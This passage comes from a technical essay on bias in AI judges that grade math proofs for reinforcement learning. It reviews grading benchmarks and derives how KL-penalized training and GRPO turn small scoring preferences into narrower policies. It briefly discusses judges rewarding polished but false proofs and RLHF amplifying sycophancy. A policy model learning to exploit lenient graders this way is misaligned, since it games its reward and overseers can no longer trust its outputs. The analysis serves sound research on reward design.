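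For twelve of the models, they also measured how similar two models' solutions were. They converted each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and compared the embeddings. The more a solver's solutions resembled the verifier's own, the more of the solver's wrong solutions the verifier accepted, both within and between model families. They reached the same conclusion when they measured similarity by the probability that the verifier gave to the solver's text.

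This is evidence that graders are too lenient toward familiar solutions, which is different from being too harsh toward unfamiliar ones. Lu and colleagues report that similarity between models from different families reduces "verifier gain", the improvement from keeping only the solutions a verifier accepts. But gain can fall even if the verifier treats correct solutions the same way. Suppose a solver is right half the time and a verifier accepts 90% of its correct solutions. If the verifier also accepts 20% of the wrong ones, about 82% of the accepted solutions are correct, a gain of 32 percentage points. If it accepts 40% of the wrong ones and still accepts 90% of the correct ones, the share falls to 69% and the gain to 19 points.

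The leniency may come from shared misconceptions rather than a preference. Similar models are likely to have the same misconceptions, and a verifier is unlikely to catch a mistake it would make itself. Awuni and colleagues measured similarity with the same embedding model and found that similarity did not predict which chat answers a judge would support. This is consistent with the shared-misconceptions explanation, since chat answers often have no single error to miss, but the two studies differ in too many ways to settle the question.

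A judge that accepts every correct solution could still push a policy toward conventional methods if it is more lenient toward wrong solutions that use them. Suppose a policy uses a conventional approach and an unusual one, each correct 70% of the time, and the judge accepts 40% of the wrong conventional solutions but only 20% of the wrong unusual ones. The conventional approach would earn an average reward of 0.82 and the unusual one 0.76, so training would favor the conventional approach.

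Polished writing can have a similar effect. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares a proof grader that has a reference solution and marking scheme with one that has neither. On one Putnam problem, the grader without them called a proof essentially correct and gave it 7 points out of 7, while the grader with them found a fatal flaw and gave it 1. Among the 20 proofs on which the two disagreed most, 80% combined sophisticated presentation with fundamental logical errors. A reference solution helps a grader catch such errors, but it may also bias it toward one method.

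Some evidence suggests that AI judges are harsher on unfamiliar solutions. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compares ordinary AI judges with a different validator on research-level mathematics. The AI judges were more likely than the validator to give a correct solution an above-average score if a language model had written it, and less likely if a person had. A preference for familiar writing would produce this pattern, but human solutions may also skip more steps or use different notation, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the approach.

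Benchmarks for judges could easily miss a bias toward familiar solutions. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) points out that most contain only model-written text, and it tests the same judges on real students' answers as well. A judge that scores very well on model-written solutions may be much less reliable on work that looks different.

### Discounting unusual solutions

A judge could also give unusual solutions lower scores without making any mistake in its reasoning. As an invented example, suppose it judges validity correctly 80% of the time, for valid and invalid solutions alike. Suppose also that 90% of the conventional solutions it sees are valid, but only 50% of the unusual ones are.

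When a solution passes the check, the judge should combine the result with what it knows about solutions of that type. For a conventional solution, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{valid} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.8}{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2} \approx 0.97,$$

and for an unusual one it gives

$$P(\text{valid} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.80.$$

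If the judge reports its confidence as the score, two valid proofs that both passed the same check get 0.97 and 0.80. The difference is even larger when the check fails:

| Solution | Score after a pass | Score after a fail | Average score if valid | Average score if invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Unusual | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

An invalid conventional solution scores higher on average than a valid unusual one. The judge is still perfectly calibrated. For example, exactly 80% of the solutions it scores at 0.80 are valid.

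Whether this is a bias depends on the definition. Wataoka and colleagues define bias using equal opportunity, which requires a judge to approve deserving work at the same rate in every group. Suppose the judge in the example approves any solution it rates as more likely valid than not. It then approves every valid conventional solution, including those that fail its check, but only 80% of the valid unusual ones. The judge is therefore biased by this standard, even though it is calibrated.

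Whether a judge should discount unfamiliar methods depends on how the score is used. Someone who has to pick one proof to rely on should want the judge to use all the available evidence, including the method's track record. A training reward, however, changes what the policy writes next. A policy that finds a valid nine-cube argument has done what its developers wanted, and a lower reward penalizes it because other solutions that look similar failed. The discount is therefore a defect in training, even when it is statistically correct.

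The judge's expectation may also become outdated, because it comes from solutions the judge has seen before, while the policy's reliability changes during training. If the policy learns to use matchings properly, its unusual solutions might become valid 90% of the time, but a judge whose estimate is still 50% would keep marking them down. The initial expectation could also be wrong. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that many unconventional routes to a correct answer are unsound, but their panel was looking for shortcuts, so the results do not give the failure rate of unusual solutions in general.

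Better checking would shrink the discount. If the check were right 95% of the time, the scores after a pass would be 0.99 and 0.95, and at 99% they would be almost equal. A rational discount should therefore be largest on problems the judge finds hard to verify, and it should disappear if the judge learns that a computer has formally verified both proofs. A judge that still scored the nine-cube argument lower after being told this would be favoring something other than validity.

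## Whether AI judges mark down correct but unusual solutions

An experiment could measure any penalty for unusual solutions. The experimenters would choose problems that can be solved by both a common approach and a rare one, write a solution of each kind, similar in length and clarity, and have experts or a proof checker confirm that both are correct. An AI judge would score each solution separately. If the rare approaches scored lower on average, errors, length and clarity could not explain the difference.

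The reference solution should vary too. A judge might favor whichever method the reference uses, even if that method is rare elsewhere. This tendency is called anchoring. Suppose a judge gave these invented scores on the cube problem:

| Method of the reference solution | Score for casework | Score for the nine-cube argument | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casework | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Nine-cube argument | 0.96 | 0.98 | −0.02 |

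Casework leads by 0.04 on average across the two references, which measures the judge's general preference for it. The other 0.06 of the gap in the first row comes from anchoring, measured as the average amount a solution gains when the reference uses its method (0.04 for casework and 0.08 for the nine-cube argument). Developers could remove anchoring by leaving out the reference, but the general preference would remain.

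The test would need wrong solutions too, because a judge that gave everything full marks would show no gap. It would also need about 140 pairs of solutions to estimate the average gap to within 0.05, if the gap varied between problems with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 30 pairs, the margin of error would be about 0.11, which is larger than any gap in the table.

A test of whether AI judges mark down correct but unusual solutions should use scores for correctness. Some research instead has AI models rate how original a solution is, as *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* does on a scale from 1 to 5. Skill at rating originality is poor evidence of fair grading, because a judge can recognize a method as rare and still give it full marks, or take marks off without being able to tell that it is rare.

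Most of the available evidence comes from studies with other aims, usually to find out how closely AI graders agree with human ones.

### Alternative solutions from a mainstream model

*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests graders on different correct solutions to the same problem. The researchers took fully correct solutions from data that Lightman and colleagues had collected. For most of the benchmark's 6,216 items, GPT-4o altered a solution to introduce a fault, such as a contradiction or a missing condition. A separate set of 165 items has no faults. For these, QwQ, an open reasoning model, wrote new solutions to the problems, and the researchers removed any that were incorrect or unreasonable. The remaining solutions average 14 steps, and graders had to judge each step.

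| Grader | Score on the correct alternatives | Score on the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.2 | 83.8 |
| 14 process reward models, average | 95.3 | 57.7 |
| 7 open models prompted to grade, average | 99.6 | 56.8 |
| MathShepherd-Mistral-7B (process reward model) | 86.1 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (process reward model) | 99.4 | 68.2 |
| MetaMath-7B (prompted) | 98.0 | 49.7 |
| QwQ (prompted) | 100.0 | 63.6 |

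Graders that routinely rejected alternative correct solutions would have scored much lower on this set. But a grader that accepts every step also scores 100, because the set has no wrong steps to catch. MetaMath-7B probably scored 98.0 by accepting nearly everything, given how badly it did on the rest of the benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B is better evidence that a grader can recognize correct alternatives. It accepted nearly all of them, and it had the best overall score of the process reward models, so it can tell at least some wrong steps from right ones.

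A larger problem is that the alternative solutions may not be unusual. Song and colleagues required them to be correct but did not measure how common the approaches were. A mainstream model asked for another solution will often produce another standard one, or the same one with different steps. QwQ's perfect score also came from grading solutions it had written itself.

The scores could also miss a small preference, because the benchmark only checks whether a process reward model would call a step correct. In training, the probability the model assigns to each step may matter too. Under the product rule that Lightman and colleagues used, a solution with 14 steps scores 0.87 if each step gets 0.99, but only 0.49 if each gets 0.95, even though the benchmark would normally count every step in both solutions as accepted.

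PRMBench therefore makes it unlikely that current graders reject every method except the one they would produce first. It does not show whether they give rarer methods somewhat lower scores, and the claim about training requires only that smaller bias.

### A grader with the instructor's solution

The most direct report of a penalty for correct but unusual solutions comes from *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a study of grading in an undergraduate course on economics and computing. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and an AI system each graded the same 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question, the hardest on the assignment, whose parts were linked.

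The AI system used three copies of o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. Two graded the answer independently, and the third chose the better of the two gradings. All three saw the problem, the marking scheme and the instructor's solution. The grading instructions stated twice that a student's answer did not have to match that solution, but Mahinpei and colleagues observed that the system sometimes compared the answer directly with the solution and gave a lower mark when the student's approach differed significantly.

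They do not say how often this happened, or whether the answers that lost marks were otherwise correct. The system was also harsh in ways unrelated to the choice of method. It treated some mistakes as more serious than the assistants did and required students to write out steps that the course allowed them to skip. An unfamiliar approach may leave out different steps than the instructor's does, so a student who lost marks for a missing step could appear to have been penalized for the approach.

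For the quality of the solution, the human assistants chose the same level of the marking scheme 86.7% of the time. The system agreed with the graduate assistants 67.3% of the time and with the undergraduates 62.7% of the time. On the last part of the question, the humans agreed with each other 93.3% of the time, but the system agreed with either group only 33.3% of the time. These gaps are large enough that the system could be penalizing unusual approaches, but the figures don't separate that from other causes of disagreement.

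An earlier pilot offers a rough check on whether seeing the instructor's solution anchors the grader to one method. While choosing their instructions, Mahinpei and colleagues ran o3-mini with and without that solution. On long proofs that contained no mistakes, o3-mini agreed with the human mark for solution quality 52% of the time with the solution and 48% without it. Strong anchoring should have lowered agreement on this correct work. But the pilot covered only two such problems, and each figure is uncertain by more than 20 percentage points either way, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

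A proof without mistakes should get the top mark or close to it, so most of the disagreements probably came from o3-mini deducting marks. Since agreement was low, correct proofs seem to have lost marks often, whether or not the grader had a particular solution to compare them with.

The marking scheme also affects how many marks a solution loses over a small doubt. In a sample scheme from the course, a fully correct solution earns 8 points and the next level down earns 6.5, so the smallest deduction a grader can make for slight reservations about an unfamiliar argument is 19% of the marks. In the cube example, the nine-cube argument lost only 10%.

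### What references and marking schemes do to the scores

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* tests references and marking schemes more systematically. Its dataset, ProofBench, contains 435 proofs by three AI models of 145 problems from the Putnam and from olympiads for advanced school students. Experts scored each proof from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme for each problem. They were told to treat the scheme as a guide and to credit valid approaches that it did not anticipate.

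Gemini 2.5 Pro, an AI model, wrote these grading schemes from the reference solutions. Experts judged about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality, but noticed that the schemes usually gave partial credit for steps in the official solution. For one olympiad problem, the human-written scheme gave credit according to how strong a bound the student had proved, by any method, while the AI-written scheme divided the credit among the steps of the official solution.

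A problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a root that is not a real number. The grading scheme gives two of the seven points for a pigeonhole argument showing that two related polynomials must both lack the same power of $x$. It gives two more for deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row. For the last step, the scheme accepts either of two proofs, both of which appear in the reference solution. A complete proof that never used the pigeonhole argument could lose four points if the judge read the scheme literally.

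How literally judges read marking schemes depends partly on their instructions. One version of the instructions was to follow the scheme but give equal credit for valid alternatives, and another was to keep strictly to the scheme and penalize any deviation. In the table, bias is the judge's average score minus the experts', and rank agreement is how closely the judge's ranking of the proofs for each problem matched the experts', with 1 being a perfect match.

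| Judge | Instruction | Average error (points out of 7) | Bias | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Credit alternatives | 0.96 | −0.01 | 0.50 |
| o3 | Penalize deviations | 1.10 | −0.30 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | Credit alternatives | 1.37 | +0.76 | 0.48 |
| o4-mini | Penalize deviations | 1.27 | +0.40 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Credit alternatives | 1.34 | +0.63 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Penalize deviations | 1.23 | +0.32 | 0.48 |

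The strict instruction lowered the scores of all three judges by about a third of a point. This made o3's grading worse, because its scores had been right on average. The other two judges had been too generous, so their average error fell. A developer who chose instructions by average error would therefore tell these two judges to penalize deviations, including valid ones.

That could be a bad choice for training, because rank agreement fell for all three judges. GRPO compares solutions to the same problem, so lowering all their scores equally changes nothing, but ranking a sound proof below a weaker one trains the policy to favor the weaker one. The rank figures are rough because each problem has only three proofs.

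A reference solution can make a judge more lenient. In the main comparison, giving judges a reference solution along with the marking scheme raised the average score for all six, by between 0.3 and 0.8 points. GPT-4o scored proofs 1.0 point too high with the scheme alone and 1.8 points too high with both. Judges without a scheme, however, gave lower scores when they had a reference.

o3 also scored good proofs higher when it had a reference solution and a marking scheme. Among proofs that the experts had given 5 to 7 points, its scores were 0.8 points higher on average with both than with neither. If the extra material had made o3 insist strongly on the official method, it should have lowered the scores of good proofs that used another method. This may have happened, but if there were only a few such proofs, the average would still have risen because the other proofs gained.

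References and marking schemes can also raise the scores of incorrect proofs. The study's best grader, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with both aids and combines the scores. It sometimes gave high marks to a proof whose sections and lemmas closely followed the marking scheme but whose central claim was false. In one such proof, for a 2025 Asian Pacific olympiad problem, the false claim was that a condition held for a whole range of values. In training, this leniency would also steer a policy toward the official method.

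### Correct work that judges reject

If judges penalize unusual approaches, the proofs they undervalue should include many such approaches. ProofGrader scored 12.2% of proofs more than one point too low, and 10.8% more than one point too high. The researchers read 50 of the proofs with large scoring errors and identified three main reasons for the low scores, none of which was an unusual method. ProofGrader deducted points for an abandoned first attempt in a proof that later succeeded, penalized the same flaw twice, or deducted points for not proving trivial steps.

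One of their examples does involve a choice of method. A proof of a geometry problem from the 2023 USA Mathematical Olympiad used coordinates and gave one point the wrong label. ProofGrader then treated every later claim about angles and lines as unproved, although the approach was valid and the main argument was sound. Coordinates may be a less common method for that problem, but the label was wrong, and the study has no classical proof with the same error for comparison.

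The penalty for abandoned attempts could matter more in training. In one case, ProofGrader gave a very low score to a proof that began with incorrect equations but then started again and reached a valid result. A policy that tries a standard method, fails and then finds another would lose marks in the same way. It could learn to stop exploring in its written solutions, even if the judge accepted the second method.

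*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with human specialists on proofs in university mathematics. Five AI models attempted 272 problems in ten fields, and 48 specialists scored the proofs. The specialists had explicit instructions to give full credit to a complete proof that took a different path from the reference. Seven AI judges then scored the same proofs. The specialists gave 67.7% of the proofs at least 0.9 out of 1, the score that counted as a pass.

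The judges' leniency was a larger problem than their strictness. DeepSeek-V3 was the judge most likely to fail a proof that the specialists had passed, doing so 12.3% of the time, but it also passed 39.6% of the proofs they had failed. Given 1,000 proofs with the specialists' pass rate, it would fail about 83 good proofs and pass about 128 bad ones. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of the bad proofs.

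Gonzalez and colleagues infer from DeepSeek-V3's rejections that it fails to generalize beyond standard proof templates, but they did not sort the rejected proofs by approach. The overall rejection rate doesn't show whether the model is biased against unusual proofs either. If one good proof in ten used an unusual approach, a judge that rejected half of those and 8% of the others would reject about 12% overall, close to DeepSeek-V3's rate, but so would an unbiased judge that rejected 12% of both kinds.

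Differences between fields do not fit the template explanation very well. Judges were harshest in complex analysis, where DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs 0.14 lower than the specialists did and Grok 4 scored them 0.15 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues write that proofs in that field often follow a recipe, and that judges probably objected to steps specialists take for granted. Judges were most generous in combinatorics, which often requires a new construction. Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs there 0.36 higher than the specialists did.

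This comparison between fields is only suggestive, because the quality of the proofs differed too. Models did very well in complex analysis, so the judges had little room to score them higher than the specialists did. In combinatorics many proofs were bad, which gave a lenient judge more chances to score too high. For algorithms, Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that judges penalized correct pseudocode for departing from familiar patterns, but the average differences were small (0.05 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.07 for Grok 4).

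They also gave the judges a second marking scheme, which told them to penalize advanced theorems that the course had not covered unless the proof derived them. In effect, this asked the judges to prefer textbook methods. GPT-5.2 Pro, the judge they analyzed most closely, hardly changed. Its correlation with the specialists fell from 0.69 to 0.67, and its average error rose from 0.13 to 0.14. Under the new scheme, the average score fell from 0.957 to 0.926 for Gemini 3 Pro's proofs and from 0.883 to 0.866 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

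GPT-5.2 Pro largely ignored an instruction to penalize unexpected methods, and o3-mini sometimes penalized them against instructions, so developers can't assume that a judge will follow an instruction about alternative methods. The two graders differ greatly in ability, though. On ProofBench, only the strongest judge graded best when it was allowed to credit alternatives, so the penalty may be mainly a weakness of less capable judges. If so, developers who can afford a strong judge for every rollout could largely avoid it.

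### Students' own solutions

All the proofs in ProofBench and QEDBench came from AI models, which may rarely produce an approach that is unusual for another model. *RealMath-Eval* compares 224 answers from real high-school exams, 16 for each of 14 problems, with 224 answers that AI models wrote to the same problems while role-playing as students. Human experts marked both sets, and the AI judges were given the reference solution with points assigned to its steps.

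All four AI judges scored students' answers less accurately than AI-written ones, although for DeepSeek-V3.2 the mean squared errors were close, at 7.57 and 7.12. Gemini 3 Pro's were 2.96 and 1.24, which correspond to typical errors of about 1.7 and 1.1 points on problems whose published examples are worth 14 points. Its score was at least two points off for 28.7% of the students' answers and 12.8% of the AI-written ones. Two human markers differed from each other much less, with a mean squared error of 0.18.

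The students' reasoning was also harder for language models to predict. A small Qwen model had a perplexity of 90 on the students' steps and 17 on the AI-written ones, and two other models showed smaller differences in the same direction. These measurements cover only passages where the answer lost marks, so they compare unfamiliar mistakes with familiar ones. They are consistent with the idea that judges do worse on unfamiliar reasoning, but they don't show how a judge treats a surprising step that is correct.

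A more useful check is to look at what the judge and the experts disagreed about. The researchers examined the 64 student answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was at least two points off, using an AI classifier whose labels human experts then corrected. They had prepared four categories:

| Source of disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| How heavily to penalize an error, and whether to credit the work after it | 26 |
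| How complete the logic must be | 20 |
| Skipped steps, undefined variables or unusual formatting | 18 |
| A valid alternative method missing from the marking scheme | 0 |

None of the 64 large disagreements fell into the fourth category, which covered mistakes in both directions, including cases where the judge recognized a valid method that the human marker had missed. *RealMath-Eval* does not state this zero, but the counts for the other three categories add up to 64.

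In one case Gemini 3 Pro gave too much credit to an alternative solution. The problem was to find when a certain sequence is geometric (each term is a fixed multiple of the one before). The student assumed that it was geometric, manipulated a formula for the sums of its terms, got a value and left the second part blank. Gemini called this an efficient alternative to the reference method and awarded 7 out of 14 points. The expert gave 1 point because the student had not established the relation between the terms or checked that the result was geometric.

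This is the best evidence against a large penalty, since people wrote the solutions and the researchers had a category for unrecognized methods. It is weaker evidence against a small one. The sample would have excluded a one-point deduction, but a reward that is consistently one point lower could still influence training. Exam questions of this kind may also leave little room for unusual methods. The experts also used the same marking scheme as the judge, so if both undervalued an unfamiliar method, they would have agreed.

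To test whether presentation caused the judge's errors, the researchers had a model rewrite 72 badly graded answers in a standard textbook style while keeping the reasoning and the mistakes. Gemini's grades were still at least two points off on 88.9% of them, which suggests that untidy writing was not the main problem. But the rewriting unexpectedly made the steps harder to predict, raising their perplexity under the Qwen model from 90 to 261. The test therefore cannot show what would happen if the same reasoning became more familiar to the judge.

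The exam results may not apply to research-level mathematics, where the AI judges in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* assessed correct human solutions more harshly than another validator did.

### Unfinished attempts

Judges may be most unfair to unusual approaches when the solution is unfinished. A judge can check a complete proof line by line without having a solution of its own. But to give fair partial credit for an unfinished one, it has to estimate how much progress the attempt has made and whether the approach can be completed.

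Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) explain in *REFGRADER* that knowing one way to solve a problem is not enough for a judge to assess how much progress a student has made by another. If a student has built half of the matching between towers of eight and towers of nine, a judge that can only complete the casework has little basis for deciding whether the attempt is nearly finished or hopeless.

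One study tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a grader on two sets of AI-written solutions to olympiad problems. One set covered 90 problems that had been candidates for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other contained 385 solutions from a public competition benchmark, though many zero-score solutions were dropped to balance it. Without a reference solution, the grader recognized complete proofs well but struggled with incomplete ones, mostly giving them too much credit. It almost never gave less than 3 points out of 7, even for solutions that made no progress.

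Mahdavi and colleagues then supplied reference solutions from an online forum where people post many solutions to the same problem. A model grouped these by similarity and picked the group closest to the solution being graded. In the full version, it also divided that reference into main ideas and split the points among them. The figures below are average errors in points out of 7.

| Grading method | Competition benchmark | Olympiad candidates |
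|---|---|---|
| No reference | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Closest reference, no marking scheme | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Closest reference and a marking scheme based on it | 1.49 | 1.26 |

Most of the improvement came with the marking scheme, and two other ways of distributing the points did slightly better. The argument for matching the reference to the approach of the solution being graded is sensible, but the size of the benefit is unknown because no method was tested with a reference that took a different approach.

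Matching also depends on forum users having already found the unusual approach and written it up correctly. This system counts a contradiction with the reference as an error in the solution, so a correct solver could lose marks because of a faulty write-up like the one for the AIME tangent problem.

None of these results shows that unfinished unusual attempts score lower than unfinished conventional ones. The grader without a reference gave partial work too much credit in general, and Mahdavi and colleagues did not separate its errors by approach. But the risk of such a bias is greatest on problems the policy cannot yet solve, because nearly every rollout is incomplete and the judge's estimates of partial progress determine which approaches training reinforces.

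## How a small scoring preference becomes a narrower policy

Suppose a judge scores conventional solutions 0.1 higher than equally good unusual ones. Training on those scores can leave a policy's mix of approaches nearly unchanged or nearly eliminate the unusual approach, depending largely on the weight of the KL penalty and how the training method rescales the scores.

### The policy that KL-penalized training aims for

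Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability of solution $y$ before training, $R(y)$ its reward and $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y) R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the starting policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of the solution. Add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that probabilities sum to 1, then set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

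$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best policy is the starting policy with each probability multiplied by an exponential function of the reward. When two approaches $A$ and $B$ differ in score by $\delta$, $Z$ cancels from their odds:

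$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\, e^{\delta/\beta}.$$

Suppose the policy starts out using the conventional approach three times as often as the unusual one, with $\delta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$. The odds of using the conventional approach then grow by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$, from 3:1 to about 22:1, and its share rises from 75% to 96%.

The same formula determines how far training reduces errors. The table assumes that, before training, half of the policy's solutions are correct and 75% of those are conventional. The judge scores wrong solutions 0, correct unusual ones 0.9 and correct conventional ones 1.

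| $\beta$ | Correct solutions | Conventional share of correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 79% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 89% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 96% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

As $\beta$ decreases, most of the gain in accuracy comes before most of the narrowing. Lowering $\beta$ below about 0.2 reduces this policy's variety and adds almost no accuracy. On a harder problem, where only 1% of solutions were correct at the start, a $\beta$ of 0.2 would raise accuracy to just 57%, so a developer would have a reason to choose a lower value.

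Many developers choose much lower values of $\beta$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that at a commonly used weight of 0.001, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than $10^{43}$ at the optimum. Training runs stop long before they reach it, but the figure shows that a penalty this weak offers almost no protection. Replacing the frozen copy during training, as *DeepSeek-R1* did, weakens the protection further. If each stage reached its optimum, three stages at a $\beta$ of 0.05 would take the odds from 3:1 to about 1,200:1.

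### When the judge rewards familiarity itself

A fixed gap of 0.1 is the simplest kind of preference. With typicality bias, the gap depends on how unusual the solution is. In the model that Zhang and colleagues proposed for human ratings, the reward is the solution's true quality plus $\alpha \log \pi_0(y)$. Putting this into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}\, e^{(\alpha/\beta) \log \pi_0(y)} = \pi_0(y)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

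Among solutions of equal quality, training raises each starting probability to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a policy uses three equally good approaches 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, so the exponent is 2. Squaring the shares gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which rescale to 78%, 20% and 2%. An exponent of 3 would give 89%, 11% and 0.4%.

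Zhang and colleagues' estimate of $\alpha$ cannot be used directly in this formula, because the estimate uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole solution.

Applying the exponent to approaches is also a simplification, because the formula describes complete texts. Suppose casework has a 60% share spread evenly over 1,000 ways of writing it, and the nine-cube argument has a 30% share spread evenly over ten. Each nine-cube text is then 50 times as likely as each casework text. With an exponent of 2, the nine-cube argument would get 96% of the two approaches' combined share. A judge that favors familiar text could therefore promote the less common approach if it is usually written in fewer ways. The 78/20/2 result requires a judge that favors familiar methods, which the perplexity studies did not test for. The formula for a fixed gap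 is safer, since it holds exactly for approaches if every solution using the same approach gets the same score.

There is some evidence that training acts on whole approaches. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, took correct solutions from a Qwen model and had another model sort them by method. They used gradients to estimate how reinforcing one solution would change the probability of another. Solutions that shared a method strongly reinforced each other, while those with different methods had little or negative effect on each other. Rewarding one solution that uses casework should therefore make other casework solutions more likely.

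### How GRPO magnifies the gap

GRPO rescales scores before using them. Suppose a policy writes eight correct solutions to the cube problem, six by casework and two by the nine-cube argument. If they are scored only on their final answers, all eight get an advantage of zero.

Now suppose a judge gives the casework solutions 0.9 and the nine-cube solutions 0.8. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.0433, so the advantages are

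$$\frac{0.9 - 0.875}{0.0433} \approx +0.58 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.8 - 0.875}{0.0433} \approx -1.73.$$

Right and wrong answers got exactly these advantages when 12 of 16 rollouts passed the answer check, so GRPO discourages the correct nine-cube argument as strongly as it would a wrong answer.

A smaller preference would do the same. Scores of 0.801 and 0.800 also give +0.58 and −1.73. If a fraction $p$ of the group is conventional, the standard deviation is $\delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the difference between the two advantages is

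$$\frac{\delta}{\delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

The gap $\delta$ cancels. The difference is at least 2 and grows as the unusual approach becomes rarer. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two rollouts, only the sign of the gap matters. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, but this has little effect unless the gap is about as small as the constant.

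The rescaling also weakens the KL penalty, which now has to counteract a score difference of at least 2 instead of 0.1. In an idealized case, groups are large, scoring has no noise, every solution is correct and the starting odds are 3 to 1. The penalty can then stop the shift toward the conventional approach only if $\beta$ is at least about 2.5, but *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04.

Wrong answers in the group reduce the effect. If two of the six casework solutions are wrong and score 0, the standard deviation rises to 0.38. The advantages become +0.66 for correct casework, +0.40 for the nine-cube argument and −1.72 for the wrong solutions. Training now encourages both correct approaches, and the gap between their advantages is 0.26 instead of 2.31. A judge's preference therefore has the most influence on problems the policy already solves reliably, and these become more common as training succeeds.

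Pass-or-fail rewards don't have this problem because dividing by the standard deviation changes little. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that the standard deviation varies by a factor of at most 1.51 across groups of eight with both passes and failures. The division can have a far larger effect on fractional rewards. In the paper's recommender system, where 40 people's choices determined the reward, one person's choice could produce the same advantage as a unanimous choice by all 40. The paper treats this as a worst case, since one training run with fractional rewards diverged but another worked.

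Dr. GRPO is one of the variants that leave out the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) argues that the real difference between these methods is how they treat the standard deviation. Without the division, the advantages in the all-correct example would be +0.025 and −0.075, about 23 times smaller.

### What scoring noise changes

The example assumes that the judge always gives the same approach the same score. Real judges are less consistent. If each score also varies randomly with a standard deviation of $s$, the average difference between the two advantages is roughly

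$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\delta^2 p(1-p) + s^2}}.$$

With a gap of 0.1 and a conventional share of 75%, the difference falls from 2.31 without noise to about 0.92 when $s$ is 0.1 and 0.33 when $s$ is 0.3. Noise also makes the size of the preference matter again. A gap of 0.01 would produce a difference of only about 0.1 when $s$ is 0.1, so a preference much smaller than the judge's random error has little effect on any one update.

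A small scoring preference can still add up over thousands of updates because it pushes the same way each time, whereas random errors tend to cancel. Those errors also do harm, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, and a small standard deviation magnifies whatever differences the group contains. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the minimum error in GRPO's estimated update for a problem doubles when the variance of that problem's rewards halves. GRPO's updates are therefore noisiest for groups of solutions that are all correct and have nearly tied scores.

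*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the division by training models with and without it. Leaving it out improved both the quality and the diversity of the answers when the rewards were graded and noisy, but made little difference when they were sparse and free of noise. The graded rewards were for open-ended writing tasks, not derivations, but an AI judge's scores for proofs are also graded and noisy.

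### When the preference does not narrow the policy

A general condition for amplification comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users' false beliefs. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when KL-penalized training makes any given feature of a response more common. Here, the feature is the conventional approach and the responses are correct solutions. Let $p$ be the conventional share at the start. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over conventional solutions, $m_0$ the same average over unusual ones, and $Z$ the average over both. The share then changes by

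$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

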